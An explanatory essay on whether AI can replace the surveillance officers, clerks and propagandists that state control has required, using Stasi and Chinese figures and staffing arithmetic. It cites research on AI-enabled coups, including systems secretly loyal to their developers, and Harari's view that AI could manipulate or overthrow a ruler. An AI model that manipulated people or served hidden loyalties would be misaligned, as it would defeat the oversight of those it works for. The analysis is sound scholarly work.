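# AI in place of surveillance officers, bankers and propagandists: the concern and the evidence

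## Why controlling a population has taken so many people

To control a population, a government finds out what people do and say, records it, and uses the record to steer or punish them. Governments that tried to do this to everyone, not just a few suspects, have needed enormous staffs of police officers, clerks, postal inspectors, telephone listeners and propaganda writers, as well as neighbours willing to report on neighbours. The concern now is that artificial intelligence could do much of this work cheaply and without rest. Usable figures on how many people the work has occupied exist for East Germany before 1990 and for present-day China.

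Such work is done by a bureaucracy, a body of paid officials who collect information, keep records and apply rules to individual cases. Tax offices and secret police forces are both bureaucracies. A ruler cannot deal with a million people in person, so he gives officials a rule to apply to each of them.

State control involves five jobs. Collecting information covers opening letters, tapping telephones, watching streets and taking reports on people from informants outside the police. Filing means storing that information so that someone can later find it under a person's name. Deciding means choosing what to do about a particular person, such as whether to issue a passport or send the police to visit. Persuading the public covers propaganda and censorship, which have their own writers, broadcasters and censors. Using force means arresting and imprisoning people and breaking up crowds.

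A state can put more effort into some of these jobs so that it needs to do less of others. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California, makes this point about China. According to the publisher's summary of *The Sentinel State* (Pei, 2023), he regards surveillance there as labour-intensive above all. In an interview with Mercy Kuo, *‘The Sentinel State’*, he distinguished repression after an act of resistance from "preventive repression", which uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop the act from happening. He thinks prevention costs less than shooting at crowds, though it is neither cheap nor easy. A government that chooses prevention needs fewer soldiers in the streets but many more people to collect and file information and make decisions.

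Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of records from East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, describes how the secret police inspected mail. Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms inside the 15 regional sorting offices. They checked envelopes against boards of wanted names and addresses, and examined all international mail more closely. A courier took suspicious letters to Stasi premises, where staff steamed them open, copied them, and resealed or kept them, usually within twelve hours. Clerks then recorded the link between sender and recipient in an alphabetical card index, adding details from the police register of residents. Other departments used the results when choosing whom to pursue.

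Mail control alone occupied 2,192 officers in October 1989. Its staff had grown by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, even though the ministry had been introducing machines to open and close envelopes since the 1970s.

### What the AI systems do

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise, classify and write it. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well which word comes next in a large collection of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good replies. A user supplies a request, often with a document attached, and the model produces its answer piece by piece. The same model can translate a letter, sort ten thousand complaints by subject or draft a newspaper column. It can also state falsehoods fluently. Language models are relevant to filing because they can turn a long recording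 or document into a short indexed note, to deciding because an official can ask one whether a case meets a rule, and to persuasion because they can write.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases or web accounts. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, such as a search for a name, and the program runs it and returns the result. The model then chooses its next command based on that result, and the process repeats until the task ends. A language model alone can summarise a file that somebody gives it, but an agent can also find the file, compare it with a travel record and send out a notice. It can therefore handle both filing and deciding, without a clerk to carry papers between the two. With access to social media accounts, it can also post what it writes.

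Face recognition software converts an image of a face into a list of numbers. It is trained so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software can compare a face with one stored photograph, as at a passport gate, or search for it among millions. The operator must set how similar two lists have to be before the system reports a match. A loose setting produces more false positives (people wrongly flagged), while a strict one misses more of the people the police want to find. The technology helps mainly with collecting, since it establishes who was where, and partly with filing, since it attaches names to people in footage. It needs a clear view of a face, and Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that a mask or a dirty lens can defeat it.

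None of these systems can arrest anyone. Their contribution to the use of force is to direct officers to a person or a place.

### East Germany: one informant for every 90 citizens

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff at the end of the 1980s, according to BStU, the federal authority that took charge of its files. Pei puts the total at 0.6 percent of the population. Not all of them watched people, because the figure covers the entire security ministry, including a regiment that guarded party and government buildings and a department for espionage abroad.

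Informants outnumbered these employees two to one. The German federal archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* counts about 189,000 of them in 1989, or one for roughly every 90 citizens. The earlier estimate was 174,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the higher figure when the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had just completed a new study. About 173,000 of the 189,000 worked for the units responsible for domestic security, according to Stasi-Mediathek.

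The telephone-tapping department left unusually detailed statistics on its employees' daily work. In *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, a history of the department, Angela Schmole (2006) found that it had more than 400 employees in Berlin and about 600 in the districts, most of them technicians. In the 1960s listeners wore headphones and took notes by hand. When they had a tape, they replayed it several times to separate politically useful remarks from talk about relatives. On a single day in October 1978, one evaluation unit monitored fourteen lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 conversations. It extracted 33 items it considered operationally important, including one planned escape.

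Recording then became much easier. From 1986 the Stasi installed a standard system that could tap up to five subscribers at once and record them automatically on magazines of cassettes. In the Leipzig district, the number of intercepted calls rose from 177,702 in 1985 to 248,325 in the first nine months of 1989. Schmole reports 14,945 transcripts for those nine months, about 6 percent of the calls. In the Karl-Marx-Stadt district, the Stasi intercepted 444,000 calls and transcribed 10,266, a little over 2 percent. Staff may also have listened to calls they didn't transcribe, because they deliberately discarded gossip. But the figures fit the explanation that machines had taken over the recording, while a person still had to make sense of a recording, which took at least as long as the conversation itself.

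Somebody had to store whatever the staff wrote down. BStU's *About the Archives* puts the surviving Stasi documents at 111,000 metres of shelving, even though employees destroyed large amounts of paper in the ministry's last weeks.

### China: fewer agents, millions of helpers

China publishes no such statistics. Pei pieced his numbers together from local yearbooks, in which county governments and police bureaus report their achievements and sometimes let slip a figure. He told the journal China Leadership Monitor in February 2024 that the country has about 2 million uniformed police. In the interview with Kuo, he said the main domestic security agency, a bureau within the police ministry, probably has around 100,000 agents. He calculates that China would have 8.4 million secret police if it employed them at the East German rate.

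That comparison is rough, because the East German total includes guards, foreign spies and telephone engineers, while the Chinese total covers a single bureau. But the gap is so wide that a fairer count would probably not close it.

Informants fill much of this gap. Pei estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people in China serve as general informants, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population. The upper figure is almost exactly the East German proportion. He calls this a "rough estimate", and it excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit for themselves. East German informants promised to work under cover for the Stasi, and some infiltrated opposition groups. In China, by contrast, Pei told Cheung that only about 3 percent of the information from general informants concerns political enemies, such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.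 The rest is about society at large. China also has paid "grid attendants", who patrol blocks of about 1,000 residents and report problems through a smartphone app. At that ratio, covering the whole country would take some 1.4 million attendants.

All these people pay particular attention to two watch lists. The police run one, Key Populations. In Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, Pei estimated that it covers about 35 in every 10,000 people, or roughly 5 million. Local authorities keep the other, Key Individuals, which includes repeat petitioners (people who keep taking complaints to higher levels of government), followers of banned religious groups, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Pei puts the two lists together at 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. The lower figure is doubtful, because Cheung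 quotes his range as 0.76 to 0.91 percent, which would put the minimum at about 10.6 million. These totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates, since nearly everything known about them comes from one scholar's reading of scattered local disclosures.

### Five watchers for one target

Being on a list mostly means that local officials and informants occasionally check where a person is. But around what officials call sensitive dates, such as the yearly session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign a team of five people to watch a single key target closely, Pei told China Leadership Monitor.

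Suppose that they did this for everyone on the two lists:

7.3 million × 5 = 36.5 million watchers

12.7 million × 5 = 63.5 million watchers

Watching everyone on the smaller list would require 18 times as many people as there are uniformed police. Adding every general informant in Pei's highest estimate to the police gives 17.4 million people, less than half the number needed. If all 2 million police officers dropped their other work and formed teams of five, they could watch 400,000 people, between 3 and 5.5 percent of those listed.

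Five watchers per person may even be a low estimate. Before the Communist Party's national congress in October 2017, the Party committee of one Chinese town, Cisheng, issued written instructions for keeping five people from travelling to the provincial capital or Beijing to complain. Its *Notice on “Three-Three-Nine to One” Control Measures* (2017) assigned nine people to each of the five, in three groups of three. A typical group had a town official, a police officer and a village leader. At that ratio, watching everyone on the two watch lists would take 66 to 114 million people.

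The calculation assumes that each watcher serves on only one team, and Pei does not say how long the teams stay on duty. If five people divide the day into shifts, one or two of them are near the target at any moment. If every watcher served on two teams, the total would halve to between 18 and 32 million, still at least nine times the size of the uniformed police. So authorities reserve close watching for a small number of people and for the weeks when a protest would embarrass them most.

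### Cost, and the need for cooperation

Staff limit a ruler first because they cost money. China has kept the visible cost down by spreading it widely. Pei says local governments cover about 85 percent of domestic security spending, state enterprises and universities pay for their own security personnel, and most informants are unpaid. But unpaid work still takes time. The head of Cisheng's civil affairs office, who appears on one of the teams, also had to run that office. Pei expects the arrangement to come under strain in a long economic slump, when informants would want more money, local governments would have less of it, and more people would have grievances. He told Cheung that an increase from 1 percent to 2 percent in the share of the population that needs watching could overwhelm the system.

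The second limit is that the work depends on the staff's willingness to do it. The Bundesarchiv lists the reasons East Germans informed: political conviction, a sense of duty, self-importance, hope of advancement, and fear of reprisals. Each of these can fade. Informants could also refuse or break off contact, and Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* notes that they usually faced no consequences for doing so.

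Full-time officers had interests of their own too. In April 1983 a Stasi team entered a private flat in East Berlin to prepare it for bugging. Two officers from another department reported that their colleagues had looked round for things they could use and left with a video game, an art calendar and probably a set of bathroom scales and a cassette recorder. Schmole, who found the report in the files, says the culprits promised to make good their mistake and nothing further happened.

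Reluctance is presumably more common than theft, and harder to see. According to Pei, Chinese police officers dislike the Key Populations programme because of the visits and the paperwork. Yan Qing (2020), in *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Petitioning under the Responsibility System*, modelled the teams that local governments assign to petitioners as players who adjust their behaviour to what it earns them. In the simulations, the direction of local subsidies determined how the teams behaved, and the scheme worked fully only with suitable incentives. A simulation cannot show how often real teams slacken, but this one illustrates the supervisor's problem of having to pay or pressure the teams and then check whether they kept watch.

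Staff also work set hours and wait for orders. Protests against the COVID lockdowns broke out on a Saturday in late 2022, when many officials were off duty, and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Pei thinks the authorities lost much of the first day to the delay, when a crackdown would have done the most to keep others from copying the protesters.

Cooperation matters most when a government falls back on force. Pei told Kuo that a dictatorship in crisis may be unable to rely on its security apparatus, and especially its army, to carry out orders. Even a large security apparatus can collapse. The Stasi had 91,000 employees at the start of autumn 1989, and on 4 December civil-rights activists in Erfurt occupied one of its offices for the first time.

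## The argument that AI removes the need for staff, premise by premise

If software can read the letters, listen to the calls and keep the files, a government needs fewer people for this work and has less reason to worry about whether they will do it. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Controlling a whole population has needed a very large staff.
2. That need limited control, because staff cost money and because they could refuse or neglect their work.
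3. AI can do the staff's work well enough for a government's purposes.
4. Governments will use AI to replace staff, or to reach more people with the staff they have.
5. No other shortage takes the place of the shortage of staff.

Two conclusions follow, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that a government can watch, record and influence more of its population than before. The second is that rulers depend on fewer people, so fewer people can stop them by refusing to cooperate.

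The Chinese figures show that a government could use software that makes officers more productive either to watch more people or to employ fewer officers. At five watchers per target, China's 2 million uniformed police could watch 400,000 people if they did nothing else. Suppose that software let one officer do the work of five. If the government kept all its officers, they could watch 2 million people, and their coverage of the two watch lists would rise from between 3 and 5.5 percent to between 16 and 27 percent. If the government chose to watch only the same 400,000 people, it would need 400,000 officers and could let 1.6 million go.

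So control can widen without a single dismissal. Dependence on staff falls only if people actually leave, and only if they held posts in which a refusal would have mattered. The two conclusions need different things from the same premises:

| Premise | What wider control needs | What dependence on fewer people needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control has needed a large staff | True as stated | True as stated |
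| That need limited control | The cost of staff is enough | Staff must have been able to refuse |
| AI can do the work well enough | AI can do part of the work while staff do the rest | AI must do the whole job, including the decisions a person might refuse to take |
| Governments will use it | Either use is enough | Only replacement counts |
| No other shortage takes over | Enough money, computers and data, and enough people to act on the results | No new group whose help the ruler cannot do without |

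### Needing people as a limit

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the point about refusal in detail. They note that even dictators need soldiers to use military force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, which spreads power through society. An official can interpret an order loosely, refuse it or tell outsiders about it. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems that obey only him, assuming he could make them that obedient.

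The report also separates the two conclusions, listing "increased state capacity" apart from "fully loyal subordinates" when it discusses how a head of state might dismantle the checks on his power. Its point about capacity is that governments often lack the people to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more of the public and enforce existing laws selectively against opponents, even if every civil servant stayed. The point about subordinates does depend on AI replacing officials, and Forethought worries most about this in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. An electoral commission is small compared with a secret police force, but replacing a few hundred election officials could free a ruler from more restraint than replacing many thousands of typists.

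In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson extends the argument beyond officials. He cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society. The soldiers could use force, but the country didn't function well without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace those other people too. He also points out that leaders centralising power have to offer justifications their supporters can accept, which rules out some brazen moves. A leader with fewer human supporters to satisfy would have more freedom.

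In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence in which no one plots a coup. They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If companies and governments hand these roles to AI one at a time, to cut costs and keep up with competitors, that need shrinks, and people lose the influence that came with it. Forethought compares part of this process to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that rely on revenue from natural resources to become less accountable to their citizens. A government that could rely on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. This claim is much broader than the one about secret police and clerks, since it concerns every taxpayer.

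The premise about refusal also appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a passage that Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, Amodei says the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he names four technologies that could help autocracies oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and strategic advice. Surveillance and propaganda would widen control even if a government dismissed nobody. The weapons matter more for a government's dependence on people, because they could replace soldiers.

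James Ball is more concerned with the shortage of people to look at what a state collects. He worked on the Guardian's reporting of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he argues that the agency gathered far more than it could analyse. When it had to justify its mass collection of data to Congress, he writes, the only result it could show was the detection of a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy individual rights only through "the good fortune of incompetence".

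The donation is weak evidence for a shortage of analysts, because an agency with plenty of analysts would also find little if the records contained few plots. Ball's other example, London, is more relevant. The city has cameras everywhere, but nobody watches most of the footage.

For the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the shortage is in the capacity of a state's leaders to process information. His book *Nexus* (2024) treats political systems as information networks. In Gardels' *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he describes a dictatorship as a network that sends all information to one centre, where a few people make all the decisions. Soviet leaders could not process so much information, made bad economic decisions and had no mechanism for correcting them. AI systems improve with more data, so centralised rule that failed in the twentieth century might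 work in this one.

Harari calls this a hypothesis and raises two objections to it. First, AI also makes mistakes, and a centralised system would still lack a way to correct them. Second, a dictator who hands his decisions to AI acquires a subordinate he may be unable to control. Harari told Gardels that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. If he is right, a ruler who replaced hundreds of thousands of officials with AI could lose power to it.

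### What AI does now and what it might do later

Harari's main thesis is that AI is an agent, not a tool. In his short essay *Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasts it with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He expects such agents to gain power from inside existing institutions, and told Gardels that people should worry about "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators". He compares them to a corporate lawyer, who would be helpless in the savannah but has great power inside a legal system because she knows how to work it. Similarly, AI doesn't need to build a robot army to have power over people if a bank lets it decide who gets a loan.

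Harari says that AI systems already decide on loans, jobs and university places, but he also compares ChatGPT to an amoeba and expects AI to reach something like a Tyrannosaurus by 2040 or 2050. He gives no figures in the interview for how many loan officers or admissions staff have lost their jobs. His examples show decisions passing to software, which matters for both conclusions, but they don't show whether the bank employs fewer people or just considers more applications.

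Ball makes the boldest claim about present technology. He imagines federal agents in an American city who match protesters' social media accounts to data bought from companies, while hundreds of AI-run accounts join the protesters' private chat groups. By the time a protest starts, the police know whom to arrest. He writes that all the technology for this already exists, so whether it happens depends on policy and budgets. His claim is plausible for the separate parts, but the scenario is invented, and someone would still have to make the parts work together against people trying to avoid detection.

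A more systematic account of existing systems comes from Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They compared six of them:

- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States
- the British police's face recognition vans
- SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam's program for detecting welfare fraud
- Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza to the Israeli army as targets
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, a police database in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
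- Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow metro

For each system, they traced ten stages from the original idea through purchase, testing and oversight to its current state. They then looked for features that contribute to six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion | Lavender combined a loose definition of a military target with a 10 percent error rate |
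| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist but nobody really enforces them | Analysts spent 20 seconds checking that a person Lavender had picked out was male |
| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates channels of information, including through invasive surveillance | IJOP brings together medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs |
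| Anticipatory repression | The state coerces people before they act | Moscow police arrested former protesters ahead of large holidays |
| Boundary control | Official categories exclude particular groups | Cameras connected to IJOP used software meant to detect Uyghurs |

Sania and colleagues found the features in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected the two to differ considerably. They conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a current risk and doesn't require highly capable models. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, calls the findings somewhat tentative because much information about the systems is missing. He also sees more difference between regimes than they do. He associates information control and anticipatory repression with the Chinese and Russian systems, and considers symbolic safeguards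 more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones.

The study provides limited evidence about staffing. It repeats a claim from earlier research that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, but does not count the people who worked with the six systems. It also looked for features that help authoritarian rule and left those that might restrain it for later work. It can show that governments already use AI for control, but not how often or how many surveillance staff it replaces.

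Lavender suggests that dependence on staff can fall even when nobody leaves, because people who keep their jobs can still restrain very little. The army still depended on its analysts in the sense that they could have stopped approving targets. But an analyst who checks for 20 seconds, and only whether the target is a man, is unlikely to find a reason to refuse.

The examples also show that "well enough" depends on whom the system has to satisfy. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after tests showed that it performed worse than the existing method. In Xinjiang, Sania and colleagues report that IJOP combined advanced cameras with simple rules for deciding whom to detain. Such rules are good enough for a police force that doesn't mind detaining innocent people. The premise is therefore easier to meet for repression than for welfare administration in a city whose officials have to answer for mistakes.

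Forethought is concerned with much more capable systems. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, public administration and persuasion, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It said in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, while acknowledging broad disagreement. To illustrate the scale, it supposes that by 2030 such a system needs no more computation than a human brain and that an AI company can run between 1 and 10 billion copies. They never sleep:

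24 hours × 365 days = 8,760 hours a year, about five times a full-time job

1 to 10 billion copies × 5 = the working hours of 5 to 50 billion people

No government could run short of clerks in such a world. But this result follows from the assumption about computation, so it is little guide to what a police force can do with its current software. The failure of a welfare program in Amsterdam is also hardly evidence against a claim about systems that outperform every expert.

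### Whether governments would replace their staff

Forethought notes that governments might automate their offices to improve services, to save money, or because a leader wants more loyal subordinates. It doesn't expect full automation to happen overnight. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders the whole executive branch to use AI systems that put his directives first. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the courts let him proceed.

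The resignations in this story do the president no harm. An official who resigns in protest restrains a ruler only if the post is hard to fill. If a machine can take over the next morning, the resignation only removes an opponent whom the ruler would otherwise have had to dismiss. To restrain him, officials would have to refuse in another way, such as staying in the job and obstructing it, or telling the public what is going on.

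Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), says the technology will be available to governments of all kinds, but a government that has it may still prefer to keep its staff. Jobs in the security services reward supporters, and a ruler who dismissed several hundred thousand people trained in surveillance would give them a grievance. Harari thinks autocrats also have reason to be wary of AI, because it could easily learn to manipulate a paranoid ruler. A government that keeps all its staff can still widen its control by having them cover more people.

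### Shortages that could take over

Earlier machines removed one shortage of staff but exposed another. The Stasi's automatic recorders, for example, captured far more telephone calls than its staff transcribed. If Ball is right about the NSA, it had the same problem on a far larger scale. Language models address this shortage of people to process what machines collect.

Replacing staff with AI could also leave a government short of suppliers. Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government that replaced its clerks with such a company's systems would depend on far fewer people, but some of them would be very hard to replace. Forethought fears that a company's executives could secretly build systems loyal to themselves, which would leave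 a ruler worse off than he was with disloyal clerks. The problem is smaller for work that doesn't need the best models. A government can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and run it without the developer's permission, though it still needs engineers and computers.

The other likely shortage is of people to act on what the software finds.

### A state that automates all its watching

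Imagine a country of 10 million people with 50,000 watchers and clerks, each of whom keeps track of two residents. Together they cover 100,000 people, or 1 percent of the population. The state also has 10,000 officers who make arrests. They work in teams of five, and each team can manage one arrest a week, including the search, the transport and the paperwork:

10,000 officers ÷ 5 = 2,000 arrests a week

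The watchers find 1,000 people a week whom the government wants to arrest. The officers can easily deal with them all.

Now software takes over the watching, and all 50,000 watchers and clerks leave. The system covers everyone and picks out one resident in 1,000 each week:

10 million ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 people a week

Coverage has risen a hundredfold, but arrests can only double, from 1,000 to 2,000 a week, so four out of five people the system picks out stay free. To arrest them all, the state would need 10,000 teams, or 50,000 officers. That is almost as many as the 60,000 staff it started with, and all of them would be employed to use force.

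If the ruler settles for the original 10,000 officers, he depends on one sixth as many people as before. He can choose the most reliable candidates and use the saved wages to pay them better. But he still needs them. If the watchers had refused to work in the old system, the officers could still have arrested people already on file, but if the officers refuse in the new one, nobody arrests the 10,000 people the software names each week.

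A government may not need many arrests, though. People who believe it will notice everything may stay at home, and the software can direct the few available teams to the organisers before a crowd forms. Davidson's account of military coups in Filan helps to explain how a small force can be enough. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he says that soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already succeeded. A minority can therefore win if the majority doesn't find out that it outnumbers them. Similarly, residents may each obey because they expect the others to obey and the police to come, until they see that the police are not coming.

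The state could also punish people without officers, using the same software it uses for surveillance to freeze a bank account, stop a benefit or refuse a passport. The limit of 2,000 arrests a week would then matter much less, and the ruler would need officers mainly for people who resisted physically.

Even Ball's imagined operation ends with police officers making arrests, and Harari expects people to keep pulling the trigger in war while AI chooses the targets. In Forethought's scenarios, robots take over this work too. The robots wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other troops from intervening.

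## Replacing staff, assisting them or extending their reach: how to tell

One identity helps to tell whether a government's software has replaced staff, assisted them or extended their reach:

work done = staff × work per member of staff

Take an office where 100 officials each read 200 files a year, so that together they get through 20,000. The office introduces software that summarises the files, and an official can now read 400 a year. This is assistance, because each official gets more done while a person still handles every case. The office then has to decide what to do with the time it has saved:

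| | Staff | Files per person | Files a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Replacement | 50 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Expansion | 100 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Some of each | 75 | 400 | 30,000 |

Replacement means that AI does work that staff did, and the office employs or hires fewer people for the same amount of work. Expansion means that the same staff, or a larger one, handles more people or cases. Either can happen when AI assists staff or when software closes files by itself. In the second case, "files per person" includes files that no person has seen.

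Economic models sometimes decide by assumption whether AI replaces staff or extends their reach. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which compares partial with full automation, assumes that an employer who adopts AI completes a task as many times as before, so any labour saved must count as replacement. That assumption may suit a factory with a fixed number of parts to inspect, but it suits a secret police force badly, because such forces have usually had more people to watch than their officers could manage.

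Buying a system does not by itself change any of the numbers in the table. The ACLU of Florida described video analytics, software that interprets camera footage, as a $3.2 billion industry, but customers could spend that much without dismissing a guard or checking one more hour of footage. They might need extra staff at first to install the software and correct the records it relies on.

### Five questions about any system

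Five questions, each harder to answer than the last, help to judge a claim that AI has taken over work from staff.

1. Did the government use the system? A contract only shows that somebody paid for it, and a pilot may lead nowhere, as with SlimmeCheck in Amsterdam.
2. Did the system finish cases without a person? Australia's Robodebt scheme did so when it issued welfare debts that no official had checked individually. If a person still handles every case, the savings can be large all the same, as in the office that halved its staff.
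3. Did staff fall or coverage rise? Coverage is the share of a population, or of its messages, movements or payments, that is actually examined. Payrolls and hiring records, such as those of the Chinese police, are better evidence on staff than a supplier's brochure.
4. Did an outcome change? Outcomes are things people do or suffer, such as arrests, protests or account closures. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, Moscow police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after identifying them through the Sfera face recognition system.
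5. Was AI the cause? The Moscow police might have recognised some of those 141 people from ordinary photographs. A comparison with similar places that had no such system, or got it later, would help to show how many. Similarly, an office that buys software in the year its budget is cut would probably have lost staff anyway.

### Screening ten million people

Suppose that a security service holds a file on each of 10 million residents and wants to find 1,000 targets among them. An official takes 10 minutes to read a file and works 1,800 hours a year, which makes one staff-year:

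10 million × 10 minutes = 1.67 million hours, or about 926 staff-years

Now software reads the files instead. It catches 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

1,000 × 95% = 950 true flags

9,999,000 × 1% = 99,990 false flags

An official then spends 30 minutes on each flagged person:

100,940 × 30 minutes = 50,470 hours, or about 28 staff-years

The service needs 97 percent less labour, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people the software flags is a target. The software correctly does not flag about 99 percent of ordinary residents, but there are 9,999 of them for every target, so it wrongly flags about 100 people per target. Almost all the remaining work is clearing those people.

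The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on the false positive rate. If the software wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary residents, review would take 278 staff-years. If it flagged a third of the population, reviewing the flags would take as long as reading every file.

With the original error rate, the service could keep 28 officials and dismiss about 900. It could also keep all 926 and screen the population 33 times as often, or every 11 days if it previously screened once a year. This counts as 33 times as much work in the identity, but the service would not catch 33 times as many targets. Most files would have changed little in 11 days, and the software would probably miss many of the same 50 targets each time.

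It would also wrongly flag people 3.3 million times a year, many of them repeatedly. An error caused by a permanent trait will recur at every screening. Sania and colleagues note that the developers of Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck found it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens.

Human review limits the service only if the service insists on doing it carefully. One official could approve or reject all 100,940 flags in less than four months by spending 20 seconds on each person, the time analysts reportedly gave each of Lavender's targets. But even a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people has a practical reason to sort the people flagged. The imaginary state in the previous section could make 2,000 arrests a week, so arresting everyone flagged in a single screening would take about 50 weeks, and more than 99 percent of those arrests would be wasted.

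### Checking the machine with another machine

The service could cut the work further by running a second automated check on the flagged files. Suppose that this check removes 90 percent of the false flags and keeps all the true ones:

9,999 + 950 = 10,949 flags

10,949 × 30 minutes = about 5,475 hours, or about 3 staff-years

The calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks err independently. On its own, the second check would wrongly flag one ordinary resident in ten, and the calculation applies the same rate to people the first check has already wrongly flagged. But if the first language model flags a student's joke about blowing up the exam hall as a real threat, another model may well do so too. If the second check removed only half the false flags, the service would need 14 staff-years rather than 3.

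Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies, so buying the two best products may be a poor way to get independent checks.

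These percentages can't be used directly in the screening calculation. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the service needs to know how often the second check fails on the people the first check got wrong. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a simulated job market, where 20 models rated résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of that gap reflects sensible agreement about weak applicants, so the gap overstates the models' shared error.

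Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but voting could not identify which one. The test doesn't show how much of the vote's lower score came from shared errors and how much from weaker models outvoting the best one. A security service that combined whatever models it could get would face both problems.

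Another remedy would be to send officials only the cases the models are unsure about. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions and found six that all four got wrong. The models tended to give their shared wrong answers consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, and people often take such consistency as a sign of confidence. The sample is too small to show reliably how often this happens.

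A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different information, for example by comparing a suspicious message with the sender's travel records. The same applies to human reviewers, because an official who reads only the software's summary of a file can't notice what the summary got wrong.

### What it costs to follow one person

Surveillance was getting cheaper well before language models. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what American investigators would pay to track one person by various methods. They started from a Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car for 28 days. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour, and covert pursuit took five agents. Chinese authorities may assign the same number to a key target around sensitive dates.

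| Method, over 28 days | Cost per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | $275 | Five, around the clock |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | Two, around the clock |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | Two, for two hours in total |
| Phone location from Sprint, a phone company | $0.04 | None in the field |

The beeper saved much less than GPS because two agents still had to stay in the car. Over the 28 days, pursuit took 3,360 hours of agents' time, while the GPS device took four hours to install and remove. Pursuit cost $184,800 and GPS cost $240, a ratio of 770 to 1.

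Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and, more importantly, of reviewing the data. Suppose an agent spent an hour a day studying the car's movements. That would add $1,400, raising the total from $240 to $1,640. Pursuit would still cost 113 times as much, but 85 percent of the GPS bill would be for a person's time interpreting the results.

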